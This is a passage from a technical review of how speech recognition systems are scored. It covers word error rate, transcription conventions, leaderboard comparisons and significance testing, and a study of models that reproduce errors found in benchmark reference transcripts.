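|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Podcasts* | | | | |
| OpenAI | 11.21% | 9.62% | 5.45% | 4.43% |
| Rev, verbatim | 8.03% | 12.33% | 5.43% | 4.35% |
| Rev, non-verbatim | 12.47% | 7.06% | 5.24% | 4.29% |
| *Earnings calls* | | | | |
| OpenAI | 13.11% | 6.41% | 4.50% | 3.83% |
| Rev, verbatim | 7.74% | 14.57% | 6.35% | 5.86% |
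| Rev, non-verbatim | 14.06% | 5.37% | 5.29% | 4.62% |

On the podcasts, OpenAI's WER fell by about half when either version of the transcript counted as correct. Normalisation reduced it much less, from 11.21% to 9.23% against the verbatim references. The steps were removing fillers, applying Whisper's normaliser, deleting stutters and repetitions, and finally deleting phrases such as "you know". The rules missed repetitions of three or more words, for example, and passages where people talked over each other.

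On the podcasts, the WER of Rev's verbatim setting was 4.4 points lower than that of its other setting against one reference and 5.3 points higher against the other. When either reference was accepted, the two settings were 0.2 points apart. On the earnings calls, one of Rev's settings had the lowest WER against each single reference, but OpenAI had the lowest when either was accepted. OpenAI also did best on the words that both references shared. McNamara and colleagues conclude that Rev's service was better at reproducing a style and OpenAI's at getting the content right.

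The fall in WER is weak evidence by itself, though. The program picks the path with the fewest errors, so adding an alternative should only lower the WER or leave it unchanged, whether the alternative is a legitimate variant or a typing error. (One system's WER rose because the alignment software takes shortcuts and handled a long invented passage badly.) If one of the two transcribers misheard a word, a recogniser that makes the same mistake is scored as correct. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that with three or more transcripts the scorer should use voting to correct human errors instead of accepting every version.

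Merging transcripts can also create sentences that no transcriber wrote. When the team allowed a choice at every word where the transcripts differed, the merged reference included "i'm guessing this is i'm imagine you had to guess". They therefore grouped neighbouring differences and made the program choose between whole phrases, which gives slightly higher error rates. In an earlier Japanese study that they cite, 4.6% of the variants accepted by a lenient scoring system did not seem plausible to raters.

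The wildcard is riskier still. Sedukhin and Kostin warn that frequent use lowers WER considerably, and they discourage using it when the annotator can find out the words another way, such as from a script the speaker was reading.

### Languages without a settled spelling

Alternative transcripts matter more in languages where literate people spell the same word in several ways. In *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages*, Bhogale, Javed and colleagues (2026) asked experienced transcribers to correct a recogniser's output in 22 languages, then compared the corrected text with the original human transcripts. The two differed by 20.4% WER on average. The team attributes the difference to acceptable spelling variants, a few transcriber mistakes, and audio with more than one valid interpretation.

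To handle spelling variants, they had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro propose alternatives for each word, and 61 native speakers edited the lists. Editing took 1.2 minutes per utterance, half as long as transcribing it from scratch. Accepting the listed variants lowered the WER of their best recogniser, a version of Canary, by 6.3 points on average. It also reduced Canary's lead over Gemini from 18.1 points to 11.5, and in Tamil from 17.4 to 4.3. *Vimarsha* (2026), a newer benchmark for Indian languages, uses the same method for its scores.

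Even with the variants, Canary's WER was 6.9 points higher than its WER against the corrected output. Bhogale and colleagues attribute this gap to ambiguous audio. Some of it may instead arise because people editing a machine's text can leave in plausible mistakes that they would not have typed themselves.

Peckham and colleagues tried to clean up a benchmark for Faetar, a language without a standard spelling. The transcribers mostly wrote down sounds, so a word that speakers pronounce in two ways has two spellings. Sometimes they instead wrote a word in a fixed form regardless of its pronunciation, and sometimes they spelled the same pronunciation in different ways. Only the last of these is clearly an inconsistency. Peckham and colleagues argue that linguists need both a transcript that records pronunciation, to study how it varies, and one that groups the variants, to know that they are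 the same word.

Imposing a single form for each word raised the phone error rate, so a consistent convention may still be hard for a machine to learn, particularly from an hour of training speech.

### Does a single convention wrong some speakers?

Choi and colleagues argue that enforcing one convention is unjust as well as inaccurate. They draw on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of hermeneutical injustice, the harm people suffer when a society lacks the concepts to make sense of their experience. Clinicians who treat aphasia do have suitable conventions, and record pauses, false starts and hesitations because these help to diagnose the disorder and track recovery. In a benchmark with clean references, the same features count as errors. People with aphasia produce more of them, so the harm falls mainly on them.

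To measure this penalty, the team had Rev's transcribers make verbatim, non-verbatim and legal transcripts of nine hours of interviews with 30 people with aphasia and 29 without. Rev's older recogniser, in its verbatim setting, had a WER of 9.8% against the verbatim references, 10.5% against the legal ones and 17.4% against the non-verbatim ones. The team calculated the penalty for each group of speakers by subtracting the lowest of the three error rates from the non-verbatim rate. It was 4.7 percentage points for speakers without aphasia and 12.9 for those with non-fluent aphasia, who speak in short, effortful phrases.

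Choi and colleagues propose reporting the whole range, here 9.8% to 17.4%, instead of one number. They ask evaluators who can produce only one set of references to at least name its convention when reporting the score, since this requires no extra transcription.

The measurements support the point about reporting better than the charge of injustice. The gap in error rates between speakers with non-fluent aphasia and those without grows from 13.5 to 21.7 points when the references change from verbatim to non-verbatim, but the ratio between the rates falls from 4.3 to 3.5. A non-verbatim reference for disfluent speech is also much shorter, so each error adds more to the percentage.

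The direction of the effect also depends on the recogniser. For Rev's non-verbatim setting, the gap was 10.7 points against the non-verbatim references and 19.8 against the verbatim ones, so making verbatim text the standard would have made that system look less fair. The penalty comes from a mismatch between the output and the reference, which either convention can cause. The gap was at least ten points for every Rev setting under all three conventions, which suggests that the recognisers do serve these speakers worse. The group with non-fluent aphasia had only 12 people, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the results still need statistical testing.

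Mei and colleagues, whose team includes Choi, asked people with aphasia which version of a transcript they preferred. All six who answered chose the most heavily cleaned version of the sentence about having a ball, because they felt it best reflected what they had meant to say. Some thought less edited transcripts could be useful in speech therapy, as a record of progress. Six people from one support group can't represent everyone with aphasia, but their answers complicate the argument. Choi and colleagues distinguish between the references used for evaluation and the text a product shows its users, but if users want clean text, a clean reference is a fair test of whether the product provides it.

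Applying the same cleaning rules to the output and the reference also removes much of the mismatch. When Mei and colleagues did this, average WERs for speakers with aphasia stayed within two points across all five levels of cleaning. Small differences were still enough to reverse the ranking of two systems, as Whisper was significantly better than Amazon's service with the least cleaning and significantly worse with the most.

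### When an application needs one convention

People usually choose a recogniser for a particular use, which often determines the transcription convention they need. A speech therapist who counts repetitions needs a transcript that includes all of them, while someone dictating an email wants them left out.

In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, turning on a clean-up setting cut the WER of ElevenLabs' recogniser from 12.8% to 5.1%, and Gemini's from 6.9% to 3.9%, when scored against the script that speakers meant to dictate. Nearly all of the improvement came from fewer extra words. When scored against the words that people actually said, no clean-up setting was clearly ahead. A reference that accepted both versions would largely hide the benefit of the clean-up, although anyone reading a dictated email would notice it at once.

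Lenient scoring can also hide inconsistency. A recogniser that writes "um" in one sentence and drops it in the next would lose no marks against a reference in which every "um" is optional, but its output would suit neither the therapist nor the person dictating. Wagner and colleagues found signs of this inconsistency in Whisper when they had it produce ten alternative transcripts of each clip. The two most different versions typically differed in about 15% of their characters on disfluent speech from the AMI meetings, and in none on LibriSpeech's clean recordings.

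They trace the problem to training data that mixes both styles without labelling them. In their experiments, models trained on 15% to 85% verbatim transcripts kept some disfluencies and omitted others. Labelling each training example with the style to produce largely solved this. With only 10% verbatim data, the labelled model scored around 80% on a combined measure of how many disfluencies it found and how many it got right, compared with 2% for the unlabelled one. An evaluator can ask such a model for the style the application needs and score it against a reference in the same style.

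## Why do the leading systems score so close together?

The best recognisers now differ by a few words in a thousand. In late November 2026, ten of the systems on Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* had word error rates between 1.7% and 2.4%. In February, the top five alone ranged from 2.3% to 3.2%. Half of the leaderboard's score comes from AA-AgentTalk, which Artificial Analysis describes as 469 private recordings of people reading the kind of thing users say to voice assistants. The other half comes from cleaned versions of the VoxPopuli and Earnings-22 tests.

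| Rank | Artificial Analysis, February 2026 | Artificial Analysis, November 2026 | Open ASR Leaderboard, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ElevenLabs Scribe v2, 2.3% | Alibaba Fun-Realtime-ASR, 1.7% | Cohere Transcribe, 5.42% |
| 2 | Google Gemini 3 Pro, 2.9% | ElevenLabs Scribe v3, 1.9% | Zoom Scribe v1, 5.47% |
| 3 | Mistral Voxtral Small, 3.0% | Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2, 2.0% | IBM Granite Speech 4.0 1B, 5.52% |
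| 4 | Google Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.1% | China Telecom Xing-Audio4.0, 2.0% | Nvidia Canary Qwen 2.5B, 5.63% |
| 5 | Google Gemini 3 Flash, 3.2% | Mistral Voxtral Small Transcribe 3, 2.1% (tied with Zoom) | IBM Granite Speech 3.3 8B, 5.76% (tied with Alibaba's Qwen3 ASR 1.7B) |

The top error rates on the Artificial Analysis index moved closer together while still falling, so they had not stopped at a fixed floor. Revisions to the index may explain a little of the fall, since Scribe v2 went from 2.3% to 2.2% and Voxtral Small from 3.0% to 2.8%. Most of it came from new systems, and none of February's top five was still in the top five in November.

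In the March table by Srivastav and colleagues, the top ten systems on the Open ASR Leaderboard were within 0.63 points of each other. In mid-2026, two developers reported lower average error rates across seven of the eight test sets. OpenMOSS reported 4.87% for *MOSS Transcribe preview 2B*, and Audio8 reported 5.04% for *ARK ASR 3B*. By August the leaderboard was using cleaned reference transcripts for four of those seven sets, according to a model card from another developer, Orze. Scores from before and after that change aren't comparable.

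Several causes could produce such close scores, and they predict different things.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Reference errors add a similar amount to every score | Correcting the references lowers all the scores by about the same number of points |
| The remaining errors fall on the same hard words | The systems' errors overlap, and people who listen to the audio agree that they are errors |
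| The systems share training data and methods | Related systems have more mistakes in common than unrelated ones |
| Averages hide opposite strengths | Gaps are wide on single test sets and change direction between them |
| The systems are about equally good | Scores stay close on new recordings of other kinds of speech |

### Reference errors and shared mistakes

The formula for measured WER implies that reference errors that are independent of the systems' mistakes hardly change the percentage-point gaps between systems. If 3% of the words in the Open ASR references were wrong in March, the first and fifth systems would have true error rates of about 2.4% and 2.8%, instead of the measured 5.4% and 5.8%. The fifth would be making 14% more mistakes than the first, rather than 6% more, but the two would still be a third of a percentage point apart.

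Reference errors could therefore explain why scores aren't lower, but not why they are so close. The Artificial Analysis index supports this, because it uses cleaned or private references and the first and fifth systems are still only 0.4 points apart. However, the cleaning of VoxPopuli showed that errors in real references don't affect every system equally, so they can also hide real gaps between systems and create false ones.

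There is better evidence that the systems fail in the same places. Orze combined three recognisers by voting, keeping the main recogniser's transcript unless the other two agreed on the same change to a word. On three samples of 200 segments of call-centre speech, voting removed only about 3% of the errors each time, lowering WER from 10.23% to 9.88%, from 7.24% to 6.99% and from 9.46% to 9.15%.

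If the recognisers' mistakes were independent, voting should have helped far more. If each of the other two recognisers got 15% of words wrong, both would be right on 72% of the words that the main one missed, and the vote would fix most of its errors. The actual 3% gain is only a rough measure of how much the mistakes overlap, because the other two recognisers were weaker than the main one and the vote also introduced some new errors. It probably also overstates the benefit of voting. According to a later version of the card, in which Orze reports withdrawing the system from the leaderboard, the developers used these same scores when choosing the voting rule.

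However, a vote doesn't fix wrong references or words that every system mishears, so someone has to listen to the audio to tell the two apart. Wirth and Peinl did this for German samples that all six of their recognisers got wrong. They found that the recognisers were probably at fault in just over half of the errors, although these systems were from 2022.

The leading systems may make the same mistakes partly because they share designs. Eight of the top ten models in the March table are open, and seven of those use a version of the Conformer, a type of neural network, to convert sound into numbers that the model then turns into text. In six of the eight, a large language model generates the text. Some models also contain parts of others. For example, OpenMOSS built its recogniser from an Alibaba language model and the audio component of another Alibaba model.

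Similar designs don't guarantee similar scores, though. An older Nvidia model with the same type of Conformer as the leader had a WER of 8.96%. Training data may matter more, but it is harder to compare because developers often don't disclose all of it. The direct test would be to check whether related systems get the same words wrong more often than unrelated ones. An overall error rate can't show this because it doesn't identify which words were wrong.

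### What an average hides

The Open ASR Leaderboard gives each test set equal weight, and error rates on some sets are already so low that systems have little room to differ. OpenMOSS's model had a word error rate of 1.21% on the clean audiobook test and 1.63% on a set of financial meetings, compared with 8.37% on the AMI meetings. A two-point lead on one of the seven sets moves the average by 0.29 points, and an equal deficit on another set cancels it.

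Systems have different strengths. In February, Scribe v2 led the Artificial Analysis tests of voice-agent speech (1.6%) and earnings calls (4.1%), while Gemini 3 Pro led on VoxPopuli (1.7%). Nvidia's Parakeet was third on earnings calls (4.9%), ahead of three of the top five systems overall.

Recording length makes more difference. The main English ranking on the Open ASR Leaderboard uses clips of at most about 30 seconds, and a separate ranking uses longer recordings. In March, Canary Qwen was ahead of Scribe v2 on the short clips, with 5.63% against 5.83%. On the long recordings, Scribe v2 was first with 7.32%, and Canary Qwen was almost four points behind with 11.2%. Cohere's model, which led on the short clips, was fifth on the long recordings. Srivastav and colleagues don't know exactly why, but they suggest specialised training, the way the software splits the audio, and the treatment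 of disfluencies.

### How much of a gap is chance?

A different sample of recordings would have given slightly different scores. Suppose that a system gets 5% of 20,000 words wrong. If every word were an independent draw, like the toss of a weighted coin, the standard error (the typical size of the chance variation in the score) would be

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0015, or 0.15 percentage points.

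A 95% confidence interval covers about two standard errors on either side of the measured error rate, so here it would run from 4.7% to 5.3%. If two systems were tested on separate samples of this size, the standard error of the difference between their error rates would be about 0.22 points, so a gap smaller than 0.43 points could easily be due to chance.

Recognition errors aren't independent, because a mumbling speaker or a bad line affects many words at once. On Switchboard, the error rate of Stolcke and Droppo's recogniser had a standard deviation of 2.8 points across the 40 speakers. Treating the speakers as the sample gives a standard error of 2.8/√40, or 0.44 points. The coin-toss formula, which assumes independent errors, gives only 0.16 points for the same 21,400 words. The test would need about seven times as many speakers to bring the real standard error down to 0.16 points.

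The Artificial Analysis index uses eight hours of audio, which contain perhaps 70,000 words. For the error rates of February's leader, the coin-toss formula gives a standard error of about 0.06 points. Clustering as strong as Switchboard's would raise this to 0.15. The 0.4 points between first and fifth place in November would then be just under two standard errors of the difference, if the two systems had been tested on separate recordings.

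But they transcribed the same recordings, and this allows a much sharper comparison. Take two invented systems, tested on the same 20,000 words:

| | System B right | System B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System A right | 18,860 | 140 |
| System A wrong | 200 | 800 |

System A has a WER of 5.0% and System B 4.7%. If the two results are treated as separate samples, the gap of 0.3 points is only 1.4 standard errors, which is inconclusive. A paired comparison uses only the 340 words that exactly one system got wrong. If the systems were equally good, these errors would divide about evenly between them, and the difference between their counts would have a standard error of √340, or about 18 words. The actual difference is 60 words, more than three standard errors. The paired comparison excludes the 800 errors the systems share, which removes the effect of the sample happening to contain unusually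 many hard words.

Clustering matters here as well, so it is better to resample whole recordings or speakers than to count single words. The evaluator draws a new set of recordings at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between the systems. After about a thousand rounds, the spread of the results shows how much the difference depends on which recordings happened to be in the test.

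In a small test reported on Orze's card, voting lowered the WER from 31.24% to 31.04% on 300 banking requests from speakers of three kinds of English. It improved 38 transcripts, made 34 worse and left the number of errors unchanged in another 15. If improvement and harm were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 38 to 34 would occur about seven times in ten, so this result is no evidence that voting helps on such speech.

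Small gaps can also come from a software setting. *Qwen3 ASR 1.7B hf beam4*, a model card from 2026, compares versions of one model that differ only in how many candidate transcripts the software tracks at once. On the same 1,400 clips, tracking four candidates instead of one lowered the average WER from 5.06% to 5.01%, a difference as large as the gap between first and second place on the Open ASR Leaderboard in March. The developers chose the best of five settings using those same clips, so the gain may be partly luck.

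The company hosting a model can make far more difference. In the November figures from Artificial Analysis, Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 4.1% at one hosting company, 4.5% at another and 10.1% at a third.

A paired test can't correct errors in the reference transcripts. If one system makes the same errors, it gains a false lead on the words the test counts, and the test makes that lead look more certain. It also can't show that a lead would hold for other speakers or other kinds of recording.

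### Equal error rates with different mistakes

Two systems can have the same WER while one is much better at transcribing the words that matter. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes a test of this that the leaderboard added in December 2026. People read out 300 workplace messages containing 1,482 critical values, such as email addresses, file paths, dates and amounts of money. The third version of Whisper's large model and Nvidia's Parakeet both had WERs near 10%, but Whisper's transcripts preserved 87.31% of the values and Parakeet's preserved 78.81%, a difference of about 126 values. That difference is roughly six standard errors by the coin-toss formula, so clustering is unlikely to explain it.

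However, the equal WERs are partly a product of the scoring. *VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues, 2026) scored the same two models with a reference that accepts either the spoken or the written form of each value, so a recogniser could write a telephone number in words or digits without penalty. With this reference, Whisper's WER was 5.8% and Parakeet's was 9.3%. Ordinary scoring had probably penalised Whisper for writing values in their usual written form, which hid most of its lead.

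The general point survives this correction, because other systems had equal WERs under the more lenient scoring and still differed:

| System | WER | Values recovered | Recordings with every value right |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gpt-transcribe | 6.1% | 89.3% | 61.0% |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3 Pro, streaming | 6.1% | 78.3% | 33.0% |
| Cartesia Ink 2, streaming | 9.3% | 90.1% | 63.7% |
| Nvidia Parakeet | 9.3% | 78.6% | 37.3% |

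Each recording contains on average five values among roughly 100 to 200 words, so the values have little effect on WER. One wrong digit adds a single word error but makes an account number useless. Punctuation doesn't count towards WER, but a command may depend on it. A speaker who says "double dash dry dash run" wants the text "--dry-run", and a transcript with just "dry run" fails.

Baumgartner and colleagues found a rank correlation of only −0.28 between WER and the share of values recovered across all 19 systems. A correlation of −1 would mean that a lower WER always went with better recovery. In the first version of the paper, which used ordinary scoring and 12 systems, the correlation was −0.73. Neither figure is precise, because there were so few systems and some came from the same companies.

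The benchmark is also deliberately hard. Its designers chose the values first and wrote the messages around them, and people read the symbols aloud more carefully than they would in conversation. The benchmark uses a language model to grade whether each value is recoverable, although the grades matched a person's in all 200 cases the team checked. The gaps would matter less to someone who only wants readable meeting notes.

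### Do the systems separate on harder speech?

If the leading systems were equally good, their scores would stay close on speech unlike the usual tests. People have long suspected that benchmarks make recognisers look better than they are. *WER we are and WER we think we are* (Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues, 2020) tested three unnamed commercial systems on 50 real call-centre conversations and found WERs of 16.5% to 19.2%. The best published results at the time were about 5% on Switchboard and 9% on CallHome. The paper also quotes published error rates of 46% to 73% for dinner parties recorded with distant microphones.

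Most of that gap came from comparing different systems. Szymański and colleagues also ran their three commercial systems on CallHome and got WERs of 15.9% to 18.6%, each within 0.7 points of the same system's result on the real calls, so CallHome predicted call-centre accuracy quite well. The published systems did better partly because they had language models trained on matching data, and because they received audio already cut into utterances, while the commercial systems had to find the speech in five-minute stretches.

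Those systems are long out of date, but most current benchmarks still cover a narrow range of speech. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) points out that North American and British English dominate the Open ASR Leaderboard's data sets. In Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026), the leaderboard's organisers describe scripted American speech as "often saturated". They have added private recordings of conversations and other accents, but leave them out of the default average.

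A more recent call-centre test separates the models clearly. For *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026) had 156 speakers with 14 accents of English improvise 129 hours of calls between agents and customers. None of the calls had been public before. Six of the models they tested were in the Open ASR Leaderboard's top ten in March.

| Model | Open ASR average | Calls, general American | Calls, Singaporean | Calls, all 14 accents |
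|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary Qwen 2.5B | 5.63% | 5.8% | 12.1% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3 ASR 1.7B | 5.76% | 5.0% | 10.9% | 8.3% |
| Granite Speech 3.3 8B | 5.76% | 7.5% | 18.8% | 11.9% |
| Granite Speech 3.3 2B | 6.00% | 7.9% | 19.1% | 13.3% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 6.02% | 6.2% | 14.3% | 10.0% |
| Parakeet v2 | 6.05% | 6.2% | 12.4% | 9.6% |

These six models are within 0.42 points of each other on the leaderboard but five points apart on the calls. Qwen3 ASR and the larger Granite model tie exactly on the leaderboard but differ by 3.6 points on the calls. The models are 2.9 points apart even on general American speech, so accent doesn't explain the whole gap. The calls are still easier than many real ones because speakers role-played them and recorded most of them in quiet homes.

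Scores also depend on how the software splits a call into segments. For the results in the table, a program split the audio at pauses. Granite was 2.6 points behind Qwen3 ASR when people marked the segments by hand, and 6.4 points behind when the software cut the audio every 60 seconds. Whisper large-v3's error rate rose from 10.7% with hand-marked segments to 42.9% with fixed 30-second segments. A benchmark of short, ready-cut clips can't detect this weakness.

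Beck and colleagues' reference transcripts have errors too, and nobody measured how closely their transcribers agreed. An automatic check flagged a tenth of the segments for another listen, and about 40% of those needed small corrections. If transcribers found some accents harder than others, reference errors could explain part of the difference in measured accuracy between accents. They are less likely to explain the gap between two models on the same calls.

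Transcription style is a more plausible explanation, since the references are verbatim and some models tidy up speech. But Granite is 2.5 points behind Qwen3 ASR on general American speech and 7.9 points behind on Singaporean speech, and style alone would probably not triple the gap.

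## Can a system score well by copying the reference's errors?

A system can score well by reproducing the reference's errors, and several of the best-scoring open models on VoxPopuli do. The recogniser never receives the reference while it transcribes, so a matching error must come from its training or from chance.

In August 2026, Lebryk and colleagues at the voice AI company Hume tested 11 open models for copying of reference errors. Six of the models had WERs between 5.4% and 5.8% on the English VoxPopuli test and reproduced 18% to 30% of the reference errors that the team had found. Every model with a WER of 6.5% or more reproduced 10% or less. A model would have to copy errors to score below 3%, but all these scores were well above that, so nobody could have detected the copying from the scores alone.

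### How the team found the errors

Rechecking a whole test set by hand is slow, so the team used four of the 11 models as a panel: Kimi-Audio, Voxtral Mini, Moonshine and the smaller version of Qwen3 ASR. It chose them because the sounds implied by their transcripts closely matched the sounds in the audio. Where all four transcripts differed from the reference in the same way, the team treated the reference as wrong. This produced 1,113 edits in 745 clips, which are the basis for the estimate that about 3% of the reference words are wrong. In 586 of the edits, the reference has a different word from the one spoken.

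Four models can agree and still be wrong, although 93% of their flags matched the corrections Artificial Analysis made by hand for part of the test. The panel must also miss some errors, since an error goes unflagged if even one model disagrees.

The choice of panel could also distort the comparison. Four of the five models with low copying rates were on it, and a panel of models that rarely copy could make its own members look good. Lebryk and colleagues reduced this problem by scoring each member only on errors that the other three had flagged. Whisper wasn't on the panel and had the lowest rate of all. The same six models also stand out on the errors that people marked:

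| Model | Copied, of errors the panel flagged | Copied, of errors people marked |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30% | 52% |
| Canary Qwen 2.5B | 23% | 41% |
| Granite Speech 4.1 2B | 21% | 42% |
| Higgs Audio v3 8B | 21% | 39% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 19% | 38% |
| Parakeet v2 | 18% | 38% |
| Qwen3 ASR 0.6B | 9% | 19% |
| Moonshine Streaming | 6% | 14% |
| Voxtral Mini 3B | 4% | 9% |
| Kimi-Audio 7B | 3% | 7% |
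| Whisper large-v3 | 2% | 8% |

The rates in the right-hand column are higher partly because the people also marked formatting changes, most of which the panel missed. The panel's figures are therefore safer for estimating how much copying affects WER.

### Three tests

The copying rates come from the simplest of the team's three tests, which checks whether a model repeats a known error. *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, a post about the study by Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird, shows the models' output for the "Thank you, Mr President" clip, whose reference omits that phrase. All six high-copying models omitted it too, and the other five included it.

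A parliamentary editor might well cut a courtesy, so this example could be a difference in style. No sensible editing rule would explain the error in another clip, where the speaker mentions "one thousand six hundred" amendments to a budget but the reference has "more than 1 amendments". Cohere and Phi-4 also output "1", and Canary and Parakeet output "one".

In the second test, the team silenced a number in the recording and checked whether the model wrote it anyway. The team chose numbers because they are hard to guess from the rest of a sentence. It silenced an extra 120 milliseconds to allow for imprecise timing, and also silenced every other mention of the same number in the clip. In the budget clip, it silenced the year in "2011 draft budget", and one model still wrote 2011.

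On LibriSpeech, the audiobook test, the strongest models filled in around 30% to 40% of the missing numbers. On VoxPopuli the highest rate was Cohere's, at 27%. Some of these could be lucky guesses, since only a few years are plausible in a budget debate. To check, the team repeated the count with the 62 of the 92 numbers that were hardest for the models to predict without audio. Cohere's rate rose to 36% and Canary's rose from 14% to 24%, while Moonshine recovered none. The sample is small, though, and 36% is only about 22 numbers.

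The third test uses words that have two spellings and one pronunciation. In LibriSpeech, one reference has "we should not shoot any one" and another has "the captain or anyone else". Six of the 11 models wrote "any one" for the first clip, but only two wrote it for the second.

Lebryk and colleagues measured how often a model matched the reference for each spelling and used the lower of the two rates as its score. A model that always writes "anyone" never matches "any one", so it scores zero. Choosing at random scores at most 50% on average. Eight of the 11 models beat 50% on "any one" and "anyone". They also tested "Mr", which VoxPopuli always uses, against "Mister", which LibriSpeech always uses. Six models scored significantly above 50% on that pair, and some got close to 90%.

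Of the three tests, this one gives the weakest evidence of an inflated score. Normalisation usually removes the difference between "Mr" and "Mister" before scoring, so a model gains nothing by switching between them. Old-fashioned wording elsewhere in the sentence could be a fair clue to the spelling "any one". *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same company, describes spelling switches as a broader but less severe form of fitting to a benchmark.

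### What copying is worth

If about 3% of the reference words are wrong, a model that copies 18% to 30% of those errors will have a WER about 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points lower than one that always writes what the speaker said. This assumes the copied errors are of average length. If each of the 1,113 edits is counted as a single word error, in a test of nearly 50,000 words, the estimate falls to 0.4 to 0.7 points.

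The six high-copying models are within 0.4 points of each other on VoxPopuli, so differences in copying could decide their order. They lead the other five by at least 0.7 points. On average, the six copied 22% of the flagged errors and the other five copied 5%, which accounts for about half a point of the gap. Copying therefore explains a good part of their lead, but probably not all of it.

VoxPopuli was one of eight test sets in the Open ASR Leaderboard's average, so the effect on that average is between 0.07 and 0.11 points. This is more than the 0.05-point gap between first and second place in March 2026, but well short of the 0.34-point gap between first and fifth. The estimate excludes any gain from copying errors in the other seven sets.

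Each copied error is also a real mistake, so the effect on true accuracy is larger than the saving in WER. If the system and the reference are both wrong only on the copied words, the formula for measured WER implies that the true error rate is the measured WER, minus the reference error rate r, plus twice the share of words that are copied errors. The table applies this with r at 3%. The combinations are invented, but each value is within the range that Lebryk and colleagues measured.

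| Measured WER | Share of reference errors copied | Estimated true error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4% | 30% | 4.2% |
| 5.8% | 18% | 3.9% |
| 6.5% | 10% | 4.1% |
| 6.5% | 2% | 3.6% |

A model that looks 1.1 points better can therefore be 0.6 points worse. The order doesn't always reverse, as the two middle rows show, but a one-point lead on this test doesn't show which model transcribes more accurately.

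Whisper's WER fell by more than the average model's when Artificial Analysis corrected the references. We would expect this from a system that copies very few of the references' errors, though the new normaliser makes the comparison less certain.

### What sets the copying off

Most of the models that often copy the reference's errors don't drop "thank you" before "Mr President" for every speaker, as they would if they had simply learned to omit it there.

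Lebryk and colleagues had a speech synthesiser read the corrected sentences aloud in several voices. Some were cloned from speakers in the VoxPopuli test, others from people who spoke in the European Parliament in June 2026, after every model's training had ended, and one was a stock voice. To exclude garbled speech, the team kept a clip only if at least one of the 11 models transcribed it perfectly.

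In the "Thank you, Mr President" example, six models left out the phrase on the original recording, and five left it out on a clone of the same speaker. Only Phi-4 still left it out with the voice of a newly recorded parliamentary speaker, and all 11 models included it with the stock voice. The larger experiment used a clone of a different test speaker from the one in the original clip, and copying rates stayed fairly close to those on the real recordings. So a model can repeat the error without the original clip or even the original speaker's voice.

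The team also tested real recordings from June 2026, which it had cut and aligned the same way as VoxPopuli. The new references had the same kinds of fault, including missing courtesy phrases. On these recordings, Cohere's copying rate fell from 30% to 12% and Parakeet's fell from 18% to 12%. Phi-4's barely changed, at 19%.

Most of the models that rarely copied on VoxPopuli copied more often on the new recordings. Kimi-Audio's rate, for example, rose from 3% to 14%. The gap between the two groups' average copying rates shrank from 17 points to four, with the six high-copying models at about 15% and the others at 11%. Some matches with a wrong reference must therefore have causes unrelated to the benchmark, such as words that many models mishear, or places where the panel was wrong and the reference was right. The evidence for a VoxPopuli effect is the extra copying on VoxPopuli.

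The next experiments kept the disputed words the same and changed what surrounded them. The table gives the share of flagged errors that each high-copying model reproduced.

| Model | Full clip | Cut to about one word either side | Conversation added at the end | One internal signal removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 30% | 13% | 6% | 4% |
| Canary | 23% | 12% | 5% | 2% |
| Granite | 21% | 12% | 20% | 14% |
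| Higgs | 21% | 12% | 3% | no usable result |
| Phi-4 | 19% | 9% | 5% | 20% |
| Parakeet | 18% | 8% | 6% | 1% |

The models copied the reference's errors about half as often when a clip was cut down to the disputed words. They could evidently recognise many of these words, since they wrote them correctly once the rest of the recording was removed. In a separate test of opening courtesies, Cohere included the "thank you" in its transcripts of 94% of the short clips and none of the full ones.

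Adding eight seconds of ordinary conversation to the end of a clip reduced copying even more for most models, even though the added speech comes after the disputed words and leaves them unchanged. Adding a different piece of VoxPopuli audio instead made no difference. Conversely, with cloned voices of the new parliamentary speakers, adding a piece of VoxPopuli raised the copying rates of five models by four to ten points more than adding other speech of the same length did. Granite's copying rate barely changed in either test.

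The models apparently rely on different features of the sound. Moderate background noise hardly affected overall WER, but it cut Canary's copying rate from 22% to 3% and Parakeet's from 17% to 4%, while Cohere's stayed at 29%.

### Changing the model instead of the recording

A neural network processes a recording in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every moment of audio. Lebryk and colleagues used these to look for the signal behind the copying:

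1. They took 22 of the new parliamentary recordings and made two versions of each, one followed by five seconds of VoxPopuli and the other by five seconds of an audiobook.
2. They averaged the activations over the original part of each recording, leaving out the added speech.
3. They subtracted the audiobook average from the VoxPopuli average. The result is a direction in the space of activations: the change that nearby VoxPopuli audio makes to how the model represents the same speech.
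4. They removed that direction from one layer while the model transcribed real VoxPopuli clips, and added it while the model transcribed a stock voice.

Removing the direction almost eliminated copying in Cohere, Canary and Parakeet, as the last column of the table shows. On the clips with flagged errors, the transcripts became more accurate, with WER falling by 25% to 40% against the corrected references, but WER rose against the original ones. Removing a random direction of the same size had no such effect, so the result doesn't come from disturbing the network in general.

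Adding the direction had a much smaller effect. Canary's copying rate on the stock voice rose from 1% to 11%, and Cohere's from 2% to 7%. The direction evidently carries much of the signal on real VoxPopuli recordings, but it can't reproduce the whole behaviour on its own. The method had no effect in Phi-4, and in Higgs any change strong enough to have an effect ruined the transcripts.

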